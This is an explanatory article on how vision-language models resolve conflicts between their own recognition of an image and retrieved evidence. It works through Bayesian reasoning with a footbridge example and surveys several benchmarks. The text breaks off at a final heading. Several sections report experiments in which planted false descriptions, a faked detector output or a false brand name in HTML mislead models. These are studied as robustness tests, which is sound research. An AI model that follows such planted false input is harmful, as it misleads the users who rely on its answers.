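# How multimodal models weigh their own recognition of an image against uncertain retrieved evidence

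## What is the conflict between a model's own recognition and what it retrieves?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants that accept photographs run on such models, and people use them to identify buildings, plants, paintings and aircraft. A VLM can often name what is in a picture without outside help, because it learned many associations between pictures and names in training. Many systems can also search the web, and sometimes the search results don't support the model's answer.

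Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a stone footbridge and asks which bridge it is. The model is 90% sure that it is bridge A. A reverse image search, which finds similar pictures and the pages they appear on, then returns several lookalikes, most of them captioned "bridge B". The model could answer A, switch to B, or say that the picture isn't enough to identify the bridge. What it should do is a separate question from what it will do, but both depend on where the model's initial identification and the search results come from.

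### From pixels to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. To process images, it needs a second network, a vision encoder, which divides an image into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses 784 tokens for an image of the same size. A date carved into the footbridge's parapet might fill only part of one square, so the detail that separates A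 from B can already be faint in the tokens the language model receives.

According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL puts an image's patch vectors into its context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then processes visual and textual tokens together and writes its reply one token at a time.

Now suppose the user asks when the bridge opened. The picture doesn't show the year, so the model has to identify the bridge (bridge A) and then give the year it opened. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built a dataset called PopVQA to separate these two steps. For each model, they kept only the celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos that it could name from a picture. They then asked each factual question twice, once with the name written out and once with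 the picture instead. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open VLM, got 45.3% right from the names and 27.6% from the pictures, although it had correctly named everything shown. For Qwen2-VL, the gap was only 4.3 points. These models are old and the sizes of the gaps are dated, but the result still shows that a model can identify what is in a picture and then fail to answer a question about it. One common error was to answer a question about someone's spouse or parent with the name of the person in the picture.

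A model can answer some questions about an image without identifying its subject. Cohen and colleagues point out, for example, that an athlete in a French national shirt probably speaks French.

Both steps normally draw on parametric knowledge, which is what a model stores in its weights from training, as opposed to what is in its current input. The name the first step produces, before any outside check, is the model's internal identification. Its quality depends heavily on how famous the thing is. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes sampling prominent entities more heavily than rare ones for the training data. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested naming on its own, with no further fact to recall and no writing in the image to read, and found that the hard items were mostly those whose names are rare in web data, which likely include a village footbridge.

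### What a search adds to the input

Multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG) means answering a question about an image using documents or pictures retrieved for that question. *CoRe-MMRAG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. A retriever turns the user's image and every image in a knowledge base into vectors, then picks the entries whose vectors point in the direction most similar to that of the user's image. The model reorders those entries by their relevance to the question and answers with the help of the best one. Because the retriever measures resemblance, a photo of a footbridge will bring back entries with similar-looking images, whether or not they show the same footbridge. A search agent, by contrast, is a model that decides for itself when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

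Under either arrangement, the results are added as tokens to the sequence that already holds the user's photograph and question. Captions and page text become text tokens, and thumbnails become visual tokens. Chat systems usually mark where a tool's output begins and ends, which shows where the text came from, but nothing in the design indicates how reliable it is. The model's memory has no reliability label either. It isn't part of the input, and it shows only as a tendency to produce some words over others. However a model weighs the two, it learned to do so in training.

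That balance can shift for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage of text and an image of a different passage. The two passages supported different answers, and both contradicted what the model had stored. On one of the two datasets, eight of the 13 models changed their overall preference between text and image when the order of the text and image was swapped.

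### Three disagreements under one name

Researchers use the term context-memory conflict for any disagreement between a model's input and the knowledge stored in its weights. The term covers several situations, and the footbridge example falls under only one of them.

The footbridge case is an identity conflict, a disagreement over who or what is in the image. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) creates such conflicts by taking an image of the Empire State Building and adding a description that names it as the Eiffel Tower or the White House. A fact conflict is a disagreement over something else about a person or object whose identity is agreed. For example, the same benchmark gives a false birth year for Elon Musk alongside his picture. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studies only fact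 conflicts. Its dataset has nearly 38,000 pairs about celebrities, buildings and artworks, each with a sentence that gives a false detail, such as an occupation, location or artist.

When the user asks for a fact, an identity conflict can look like a fact conflict. If the user asks when the footbridge opened, the model may give A's year while the retrieved page gives B's, and both years may be correct. This seems to have happened in an example from Tian and colleagues. Asked for the date of a pictured aircraft's first flight, a model correctly answered 20 December 1957 from memory, then changed its answer to 29 August 1970 after retrieval. They treat the second date as noise, but the Boeing 707 first flew on the earlier date and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 on the later one, so the retrieved date was probably a true fact about a different airliner. Checking it against a better source on the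 DC-10 would have reinforced the wrong answer.

Their formal definition also misses conflicts in which the model keeps its original answer. It counts an inconsistency between memory and retrieval when the answer with retrieved material differs from the answer without it. If a model answers A both before and after a search that returns a page of captions for B, the definition counts no inconsistency.

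Another kind of conflict is between what an image shows and what is usually true. In a photograph of a blue banana, for example, the fruit is easy to recognise and its colour is visible without a search. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on pictures of everyday objects recoloured in this way. All three were right more than 80% of the time on questions about the picture itself, such as "What color is this strawberry?" But when the question was about the usual colour, such as "What color are most strawberries?", Qwen2-VL scored 87% with ordinary pictures and only 47% with recoloured ones, so the altered pictures led it to get wrong facts it could otherwise supply. *CDH-Bench* (2026) documents the opposite failure in frontier models, which often reported what is normal when the image showed something odd. Even within this one kind of conflict,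 then, whether a model follows the image or its prior knowledge varies with the question and the pictures.

### Who counts as "internal"

Studies use the word "internal" for different kinds of knowledge. Jia and colleagues conclude that models favour internal knowledge over external evidence. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, report that external input overrides internal knowledge. Asked to complete "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%, which fell to 17% when it was also given an image of a wolf howling at the sun. The two results are compatible because the external evidence in Jia and colleagues' study is a supplied image with a false description, while in Ortu and colleagues' study it is the picture the model is asked about, and the internal knowledge is common sense.

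Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, divide internal from external evidence in yet another way. They treat the image as the model's own side, as Jia and colleagues treat memory, and want to protect it from being overruled by an external sentence of text. On pictures of abnormal scenes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of questions correctly from the image alone and 7.9% when a false sentence came with it. Because these papers define the two sides differently, their "internal wins" and "external wins" can't be meaningfully added together.

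When a model names the footbridge, the pixels come from the input, but the link from those pixels to the words "bridge A" comes from the weights. Its answer therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of any of these distinctions. We can't tell from findings that images override common sense, or that text overrides images, whether a model will stand by its recognition or give way.

### What "90% sure" can mean

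Confidence can mean the probability that the model assigns to an answer. A model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability, and researchers who have access to these probabilities can combine them into one number for the whole answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Other work multiplies them, which gives the probability of the whole string. If the name of bridge A has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is 0.96 and the product is 0.88. Neither is quite the probability that the bridge is A, because a bridge can have two names or two spellings and the model divides its probability between them.

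The other meaning is the confidence that the model states in words, usually because the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100. This number is itself generated text and need not agree with the token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* covers two small models and reports the finding in its title. One of them, SmolVLM, gave a readable number for only one pilot item in five, even under the best of three prompts. Earlier comparisons disagreed on which kind of confidence is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to the method of measurement, which can change which signal looks better even when the answers are identical.

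Either kind is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. On *WorldVQA*, Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions but correctly named fewer than half of the things shown. The benchmark exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues removed every item that all five of their screening models got right, along with some of the remaining easy ones. The mismatch would be smaller on ordinary holiday snapshots. Still, if a model states 90% confidence when naming an obscure footbridge, that is a poor reason to expect it to be right nine times in ten.

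A single confidence score also doesn't show which of the two steps is uncertain. If a model gives the bridge's opening year with 60% confidence, it may be unsure which bridge this is, or sure of the bridge but unsure of the year. These two cases call for different searches. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) make the same general criticism of existing methods in *VL-Calibration*, and train models to state one confidence for what is in the image and another for the reasoning that follows.

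### Ambiguous, wrong and missing evidence

The captions in the footbridge case may all be accurate, since bridge B exists, people photograph it, and it resembles A. If the two look enough alike, a search would return pictures of B whichever bridge the user had photographed. The results would then be ambiguous, because they would be about as likely to turn up if the answer is A as if it is B. Evidence is wrong when it contains a false claim about the subject of the question. A page that showed the user's own photograph of A labeled as B would be wrong, and much more damaging than any number of accurately captioned lookalikes. Evidence is missing when the search finds nothing relevant, for example only a shop that sells garden bridges.

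Missing evidence can be informative. If A is a much-photographed landmark, a search that finds no picture of it counts somewhat against A. How much any result should change the 90% depends on how much more likely that result is if one name is correct than if the other is.

Experiments mostly use wrong evidence because it is easy to produce and score. Lai and Huang also include irrelevant text and no text, which comes close to missing evidence. Researchers tend to remove ambiguous cases before testing. Zhou and colleagues, for example, discarded any entity that could not be identified from the picture alone, a rule that would exclude the footbridge. The choice of entities matters at least as much as the type of evidence. Jia and colleagues chose prominent people and places and then falsified the descriptions. Paraselli and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had already named the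 entity and recalled the fact correctly. In their data, a model that keeps its own answer is therefore always right, and a model cannot be 90% sure of bridge A and mistaken. Lee and colleagues do include questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the supplied passage is right, but their images show only text, so the model has no bridge or other object to recognise.

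## Do models usually keep their own answer or follow the evidence?

In some experiments, models keep the name they gave a picture even when a document gives a different one. In others, a single line of false text is enough to make a model answer that a plainly visible object isn't there.

The main evidence that models tend to keep their own answer comes from MMKC-Bench, which Jia and colleagues built from pictures of prominent people, places and brands. It is also one of the few tests in which the evidence contradicts the model's own recognition of what a picture shows, as in the footbridge example.

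### Swapped names and swapped facts

To build the benchmark, Jia and colleagues had a language model list the most prominent entities of each type, then collected pictures of them from Google and descriptions from Wikipedia. They created identity conflicts by replacing the name in a description with the name of another entity of the same type. They created fact conflicts by changing one detail: a person's birth year, nationality or occupation, or a brand's founding year, founder or main product. A smaller group of items gives false meanings to gestures, facial expressions and symbols, for example by describing an "OK" sign as a rejection.

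The three groups hold 757, 669 and 147 items, which add up to 1,573, the total given in the first version of the paper (May 2025). The text of the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 gives 1,593, although its breakdown still adds up to 1,573, and the abstract by Jia and colleagues on the conference website gives 1,881. Models that appear in both versions have the same answer ratios in each, and the published version adds Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

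Each model first answered a question about a picture with no other information. Jia and colleagues treated this answer as the model's internal knowledge. The model then received a different picture of the same subject, along with a false description, and answered again. Jia and colleagues calculated the shares of second answers that matched the first answer, the false description, or neither.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B could choose from four options, it kept its own answer in 81% of conflicts about identity and switched to the false answer in 15%. In conflicts about facts, it kept its answer in 50% and switched in 48%. The table shows the kept and switched percentages, in that order, for four models after one false description.

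| Model | Identity, multiple choice | Identity, open-ended | Fact, multiple choice | Fact, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81 / 15 | 66 / 20 | 50 / 48 | 26 / 62 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 / 41 | 60 / 19 | 46 / 45 | 27 / 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 / 11 | 76 / 2 | 54 / 43 | 36 / 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 / 22 | 68 / 21 | 56 / 41 | 46 / 35 |

The effect is much weaker in InternVL3-8B, another small open model. On multiple-choice questions, it kept its own answer about as often as it followed the evidence, whether the conflict was over a name or a fact.

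On average across all items, every model in the table kept its answer more often than it switched, so Jia and colleagues conclude that models favour internal knowledge. But when the models had to write out an answer to a factual question, three of the four followed the false description more often than they kept their own answer. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also switched more often than not when it received two false descriptions instead of one.

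The even split on facts is an average of two extremes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 96% of false birth years and 91% of false founding years, but only 5% of false occupations and 4% of false main products. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false birth years and 11% of false occupations. This may be because much of what a model has learned about a famous person relates to their occupation, while very little of it helps determine whether they were born in 1971 or 1974. Nationality doesn't fit this explanation well, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 71% of false nationalities. If the explanation is roughly right, though, models may accept a false name for an obscure footbridge more readily than for the Eiffel Tower, because they have learned little else about the footbridge that would support the correct name.

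Jia and colleagues also gave the models two descriptions at once, each with a different false answer. This had opposite effects on two models of similar size. On multiple-choice identity questions, InternVL3-8B's switch rate rose from 41% with one description to 53% with two, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 15% to 10%.

Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family, which runs from 3 to 72 billion parameters, kept their answers more often. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that internal knowledge influences larger models more. But larger models tend to know more, so they may simply be better at recognising a false description.

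The false descriptions in the identity conflicts are also unusually easy to reject, because only the name changes and the rest of the text still fits the original subject. In one published example, a picture of the Sydney Opera House comes with text that calls it the Eiffel Tower and says the Eiffel Tower is an Australian landmark. A model could reject that text without recognising the building. The text's own picture doesn't support the false name either, since it is another view of the opera house. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the pages about bridge B would be consistent, and their pictures would show B.

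### Noticing a conflict

In a separate test, Jia and colleagues gave the models true and false descriptions and asked whether there was a conflict. The four models were right 75% to 79% of the time on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 87% of the identity conflicts, yet in the main test it kept its own answer in 81% of them. The model seems to often detect contrary evidence without changing its answer.

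The differences between models suggest that noticing a conflict may be what lets a model reject a bad description. GPT-4o mini detected 88% of the identity conflicts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72% and InternVL3-8B 44%. They switched to the false name in 11%, 15%, 22% and 41% of multiple-choice questions, respectively, so the models that detected more conflicts adopted the false name less often. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the published figures don't show whether a model kept its answer on the same items where it noticed the conflict. Keeping an answer after noticing a conflict is a fault only when the evidence deserved more weight, and these descriptions deserved none.

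In the examples of its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a description that gave a wrong name and relied on what it had recognised, but it followed a description that gave a wrong date.

### Pictures of unlikely scenes

Models can also rely on stored knowledge when the picture itself contradicts it. In *Insight Over Sight*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on scenes that contradict common sense. They extracted subjects, actions and places from a collection of everyday statements, used a language model to find combinations that rarely occur together, and generated pictures of them with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. One picture shows a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen. If a model answers that she is washing dishes, it is probably relying on what usually happens in a kitchen.

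The final set has 374 pictures and 1,122 questions. Models relied on stored knowledge in about 20% of their answers, and did so more often for pictures with an odd action (23.8%) than for those with an odd place (13.4%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two strongest commercial models in the test, relied on it in 43.6% of yes-no questions, but much less often when it had to describe the scene in its own words. The yes-no figure may be too high. The right answer to "Is the waitress in the kitchen signing a bill?" is yes, and a model that answers no because it can't make out the bill looks the same as one that sees the bill but follows common sense.

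Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the wording of the questions, because words such as "waitress" and "kitchen" suggest an answer before the model has used the picture. Asking models to reason step by step made them rely more on stored knowledge and often led to contradictory conclusions or refusals. On their conference poster, they describe the same behaviour as giving more weight to text than to the image. Different studies can therefore classify the same wrong answer as reliance on stored knowledge or as reliance on text.

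Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built WhatIfVis, a benchmark with questions about colour, number, size, weight, and position in space and time. They report that multimodal models often fail when the picture conflicts with what they learned in training. Neither benchmark involves retrieval, so the results apply only indirectly to the footbridge.

### Models that follow false text

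Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, found the opposite tendency and called it "blind faith in text". They tested ten models on 5,500 questions about pictures, asking each question with three kinds of added text. For most of the questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. The third text was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Before each text, the researchers added a sentence warning the model that the text might contain errors.

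The study used only questions that a model answered one way from the picture alone and another way from the text alone. It then gave the model both and counted how often the answer matched the text-only one, leaving out answers that matched neither. With false text about everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text-only answer 86% of the time, Claude Haiku 83%, GPT-4o 27%, and Claude Sonnet 10%.

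This measure can understate how much false text reduces accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text only 29% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%. This is probably because many of its answers matched neither source, so false text can also cause wrong answers that the model doesn't copy from it.

One of the four tasks, identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, comes close to naming what is in a picture. A phishing site might plant the wrong name in the HTML. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the false text about 1% of the time, Qwen2-VL-7B 3% and Claude Haiku 6%, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B still did so 59% of the time and Molmo-7B-D 60%. Several models that are easily misled about the contents of a photograph are thus hard to mislead about a brand, which is consistent with the results for identity conflicts in MMKC-Bench. However, the two tasks also differ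 in that a logo often spells out the brand's name, and a name buried in HTML is less prominent than a sentence written to answer the question.

A false tool result can also make a model doubt that an object in an image is there. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B and can call tools for reading text, detecting objects and cropping images. One experiment used photographs that contained a known object and replaced the detector's output with a line of text. When the line reported that the detector had found the object with high confidence, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the line falsely reported no such object, the probability fell to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust tool outputs that contradict the image raised the probability only to 0.461, so the model still considered the object slightly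 more likely to be absent than present.

Mistakes by real tools did less harm than the planted report. In a sample of tool calls, 309 returned a wrong output when the model already had the right answer, and the model then gave up that answer in 43 of them (13.9%). The figure is rough, because another AI model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judge disagreed on 35% of the calls. A large difference still makes sense, because the planted line answered exactly the question the model faced next, whereas a real detector's mistake may have little to do with the final answer.

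Lee and colleagues tested newer models, but used factual questions that weren't about a pictured subject. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way from memory in all five tries. They then gave the model a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of the text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three tries.

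On a dataset called ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed about 82% of text passages and 89% of image passages. GPT-5.4 followed about 30% and 41%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% and 53%. These percentages are calculated from the reported gap between each model's image and text rates, which is given both in percentage points and as a share of the two rates' sum. A model that wavered between answers also counted as not following, so the two commercial models didn't necessarily keep their own answer the rest of the time. The mix of true and false passages also varied between models because it depended on what each one answered correctly from memory.

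### What could reconcile the results

Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 81% of its answers when a description gave a famous subject the wrong name, but abandoned about 82% when a text passage contradicted a remembered fact. A fixed preference for memory or for evidence can't explain both results.

The kind of conflict explains part of the difference. MMKC-Bench tests identity and fact conflicts in the same models with the same procedure. In both answer formats, three of the four models kept their own answer more often when the evidence contradicted a name than when it contradicted a fact. The fourth, InternVL3-8B, showed a clear difference only when it had to write its answers. The gap may arise partly because models recall the facts less well, since Cohen and colleagues found that models retrieve facts less reliably from a picture than from a written name.

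The form of the evidence probably matters too. In MMKC-Bench, a false name comes with a picture that contradicts it. In the ToolGate experiment, and in most of the tasks used by Deng and colleagues, the false claim contains nothing to show that it is false. Presenting the same false name with and without its picture would test whether this matters, but none of these studies did so. Lee and colleagues kept the words of a passage the same and changed only their form, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as likely to follow the passage when it was presented as an image.

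The answer format also has an effect, which varies by model and type of question. A multiple-choice question lists the model's own answer among the options, which could make the answer easier to keep. On facts, all four models kept fewer answers when they had to write them out. On identities, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept noticeably fewer, while InternVL3-8B kept more (60% when writing answers out, compared with 48% on multiple choice).

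Differences between model families can be larger than any of these effects. Claude Sonnet and LLaVA-NeXT-7B differed by 76 points in how often they sided with false text about everyday photographs. Within the LLaVA-NeXT family, the 7-billion-parameter model sided with false text 86% of the time and the 34-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. This fits the trend in MMKC-Bench that larger models keep their own answers more often.

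Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to follow whichever source gave the more confident answer on its own. When confidence was low for both, the models often gave a third answer. This effect of confidence could explain much of the difference between the two sets of experiments, because MMKC-Bench uses prominent entities, which models are likely to recognise with high confidence. Models also followed passages that seemed relevant to the question more often than plainly unrelated ones, even when the relevant-seeming passages had nothing to do with the picture. Molmo-7B-D followed the most relevant-looking of these passages more than 10% of the time. Pages about lookalike footbridges would seem relevant in the same way.

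Both groups blame the training data, but for opposite behaviours. Jia and colleagues suggest that models make poor use of outside material because they learn mostly from isolated pairs of images and captions and get little practice in combining sources. Deng and colleagues point out that most training data is text alone. They derive an upper bound on a model's expected error that includes one penalty for text-only tasks and another for tasks with images. Each penalty grows with the share of the other kind of data in training, so the penalty is larger for tasks with images. But the bound doesn't predict which source a model will choose when the two disagree, and neither group tested its explanation by training models from scratch on different mixtures of data.

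### When the model is wrong and the evidence is right

The outside evidence in MMKC-Bench was false by design, so models were right to keep a correct original answer. A model that ignored every document would keep all its answers, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from one that read each document carefully and rejected it. An 81% rate of keeping is therefore, if anything, too low, not a sign that models keep their answers too often. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial conflicts may differ from natural ones and call for a benchmark of real cases.

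The results in which models followed the evidence have the same limitation. The planted detector report and the false descriptions were also wrong, so following them led to mistakes. Nearly all the experiments in both groups measure resistance to false evidence. The footbridge question is different because the model itself may have named the wrong bridge.

A few results cover cases where the model is wrong and the evidence is right. When Deng and colleagues supplied a correct description with each everyday photograph, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 92.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 85.5% to 92.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Both models can therefore use good evidence to correct some of their mistakes, at least when GPT-4o has written that evidence specifically to reveal the answer.

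Deng and colleagues nevertheless worry that models can't tell good text from bad, because when the text conflicted with its own answer, Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text 29% of the time and correct text only 13% of the time. That comparison is hard to trust because two answers counted as different unless they matched exactly, so many of the conflicts with correct text may have been two wordings of the same right answer. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, since Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate fell by half, which would be difficult if it ignored most of the correct descriptions that contradicted it.

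Lee and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed a passage shown as an image 92.9% of the time when its memory was right and the passage was false, and 80.4% of the time when its memory was wrong and the passage was right. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap doesn't show that false passages are more persuasive. But the model usually followed the passage whether or not that improved its answer.

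Results with real tools are similar. The ToolGate study recorded an agent's best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The calls corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time and turned a right answer wrong almost as often, 9.9% of the time. In the rest, the answer's correctness didn't change.

These three studies cover details in photographs, remembered facts, and small or hard-to-read parts of an image. None isolates the case where a model confidently misnames a building and then retrieves pages with the right name. They also don't include the strongest models of late 2026, since the most recent commercial models they tested are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

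## When is a model right to keep its own identification?

A model that keeps its own answer is biased only if the evidence was strong enough that it should have changed that answer. To judge that, we need to know how reliable its identification was and how strongly the search results count against it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two.

### The footbridge in numbers

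Suppose, to keep things simple, that the bridge must be either A or B, and write E for the search results. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each name after the search:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

Here P(E | A) is the probability of getting these results if the bridge is A. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

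P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The odds after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

The model was 90% sure of A, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a page of similar-looking images, mostly captioned "bridge B", is three times as likely to turn up if the bridge is B than if it is A. The odds on A fall to 3 to 1, so the model should still answer A, but with 75% confidence instead of 90%.

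That assumes the model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. VLMs are often overconfident, and if this one is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% sure of a footbridge, the real odds of A before the search are 1.5 to 1. The same results then reduce them to 0.5 to 1, so A is only 33% likely and the model should switch to B. To judge whether the model should switch, we therefore need its record on similar pictures as well as the search results. A good record on famous landmarks may not predict how well it identifies village footbridges.

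Researchers often take the logarithm of the odds, because log-odds can be added instead of multiplied. A log-odds of zero means the two names are equally likely. In the first calculation, the model starts at 2.2 in favour of A, and the search results reduce this by 1.1, leaving 1.1.

A model can also decline to name the bridge. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, study language models whose retrieved context disagrees with what they know, and score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. With those scores, a model should answer only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely. If a wrong answer scored −4 instead, the threshold would rise to 80%, and a model that is 75% sure of A should say that it can't tell.

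### What a caption is worth

The factor of three depends on how often the source is wrong and on which mistakes it makes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derive a formula that separates the two. Suppose a source names the right bridge 75% of the time, and always answers "B" when it gets A wrong. It will then answer "B" 75% of the time when the bridge is B and 25% of the time when the bridge is A, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of three. If its mistakes about A were spread evenly over ten bridges, including B, it would answer "B" only 2.5% of the time when the bridge is A. The ratio would then be 30, which would cut the model's confidence in A from 90% to 23%.

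Both sources are equally accurate, but only one justifies a switch. A reverse image search is closer to the weaker source, because it ranks pictures by resemblance and B is the bridge it would be expected to confuse with A. A page that identified the bridge by its location would be stronger evidence, because a page about A would be unlikely to give B's location.

The rule also requires the evidence to be new. If the photograph was taken from an angle that hides the one feature distinguishing A from B, the model and the search engine may both confuse the two for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak confirmation. This matters in practice because Kawada and Kellis found that, in text-only tasks, language models more readily accept a wrong answer from outside when they were already inclined to give it.

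### Three pages with one caption

Suppose three pages call the bridge B. If their captions were written separately by three people who visited it, their likelihood ratios of three multiply to 27. The odds on A fall from 9:1 to 1:3, a probability of 25%, so the model should switch to B. But if two of the pages copied their caption from the third, they add no evidence, because they would repeat it whether it was right or wrong. The ratio stays at three and A stays at 75%, so the model should keep A. A model that counts the copies as independent evidence will wrongly switch to B.

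Most cases fall between independent reports and pure copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact likelihood ratios for three agreeing reports from one source when each report is right 65% of the time. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Three have a combined ratio of 6.4 if their errors are independent, 2.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 2.2 if it is 0.6, and 1.9 if the reports are pure copies. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the value of the two extra reports.

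Shao and colleagues then gave language models the reports and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact values, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as almost three independent reports. The researchers specified in the prompts which reports shared a source and how closely their errors were related. A page of search results doesn't include this information, so the stronger models' accuracy shows that they can do the calculation, but not that they would spot a copied caption.

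Some evidence suggests that models don't spot copies reliably. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition could reverse 13 open-weight models' preference for more credible sources. Ignoring all repetition would also be wrong. When Shao and colleagues told Opus 5.5 and Sol to count each source once, both followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got worse when the reports were independent.

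### Two ways to be wrong

The discussion so far covers what a model should believe before the right answer is known. Once it is known, each conflict between the model's identification and the evidence falls into one of the table's four cells. Evidence counts as right if it points to the right name.

| | Evidence is right | Evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification is right** | The two agree, and the model should keep its answer | The model should keep its answer; switching abandons a right answer |
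| **Identification is wrong** | The model should switch; staying keeps a wrong answer | Neither name is right, and the best response is to decline |

A model can err by keeping a wrong answer or abandoning a right one. A single error doesn't prove bad judgement, because a model that correctly gives answer A a 75% probability should choose A and will still be wrong one time in four. Assessing its judgement requires measuring how often it makes each error over many cases.

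The share of answers that a model keeps doesn't show whether it was right to keep them, because that share counts good and bad decisions together. In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicts, the model's identification is right 80 times and the evidence is right 20 times. Model X usually keeps its answer when its identification is right and changes it when the evidence is right. Model Y keeps 80% of its answers regardless of the evidence. Model Z never changes its answer.

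| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong answers kept (of 20) | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total kept (of 100) | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 92 | 68 | 80 |

X and Y both keep 80% of their answers, but X is right 92 times and Y only 68. If the test had included only the 80 conflicts with false evidence, as MMKC-Bench does, Z would have ranked first with a perfect score.

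The mix of cases also matters. If the identification were right only 20 times in 100, Z would fall from 80 right answers to 20. Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this. The score of any fixed rule, such as "follow the context" or "trust memory", changes in a straight line with the share of contexts that are right. The best possible score for someone who knows that share is a curve that never falls below any of those lines. A fixed rule can therefore be ideal in one setting and bad in another.

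The paper's experiments fit the theory. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered questions with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, supplied as context. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Methods that followed the context, or let the model choose whether to follow it, scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong.

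Pham Van and Tran also found that the size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is right. They measured how far a context shifted Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the first token of its answer. With wrong contexts, the average shift was 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it could not. In the footbridge case, a sharp conflict between the model and the captions is a good reason to look for a better source, but it doesn't favour either name.

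Real conflicts over images can differ greatly from the benchmarks in how often the model's first answer is right. Shao and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and Lu in which a second source could challenge the first answer of a vision-language recognition system. Accepting every challenge overwrote a correct answer in 18% to 46% of conflicts, so the first answer was already wrong in the other 54% to 82%, although the challenger wasn't necessarily right in those cases.

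### Comparing models with an ideal observer

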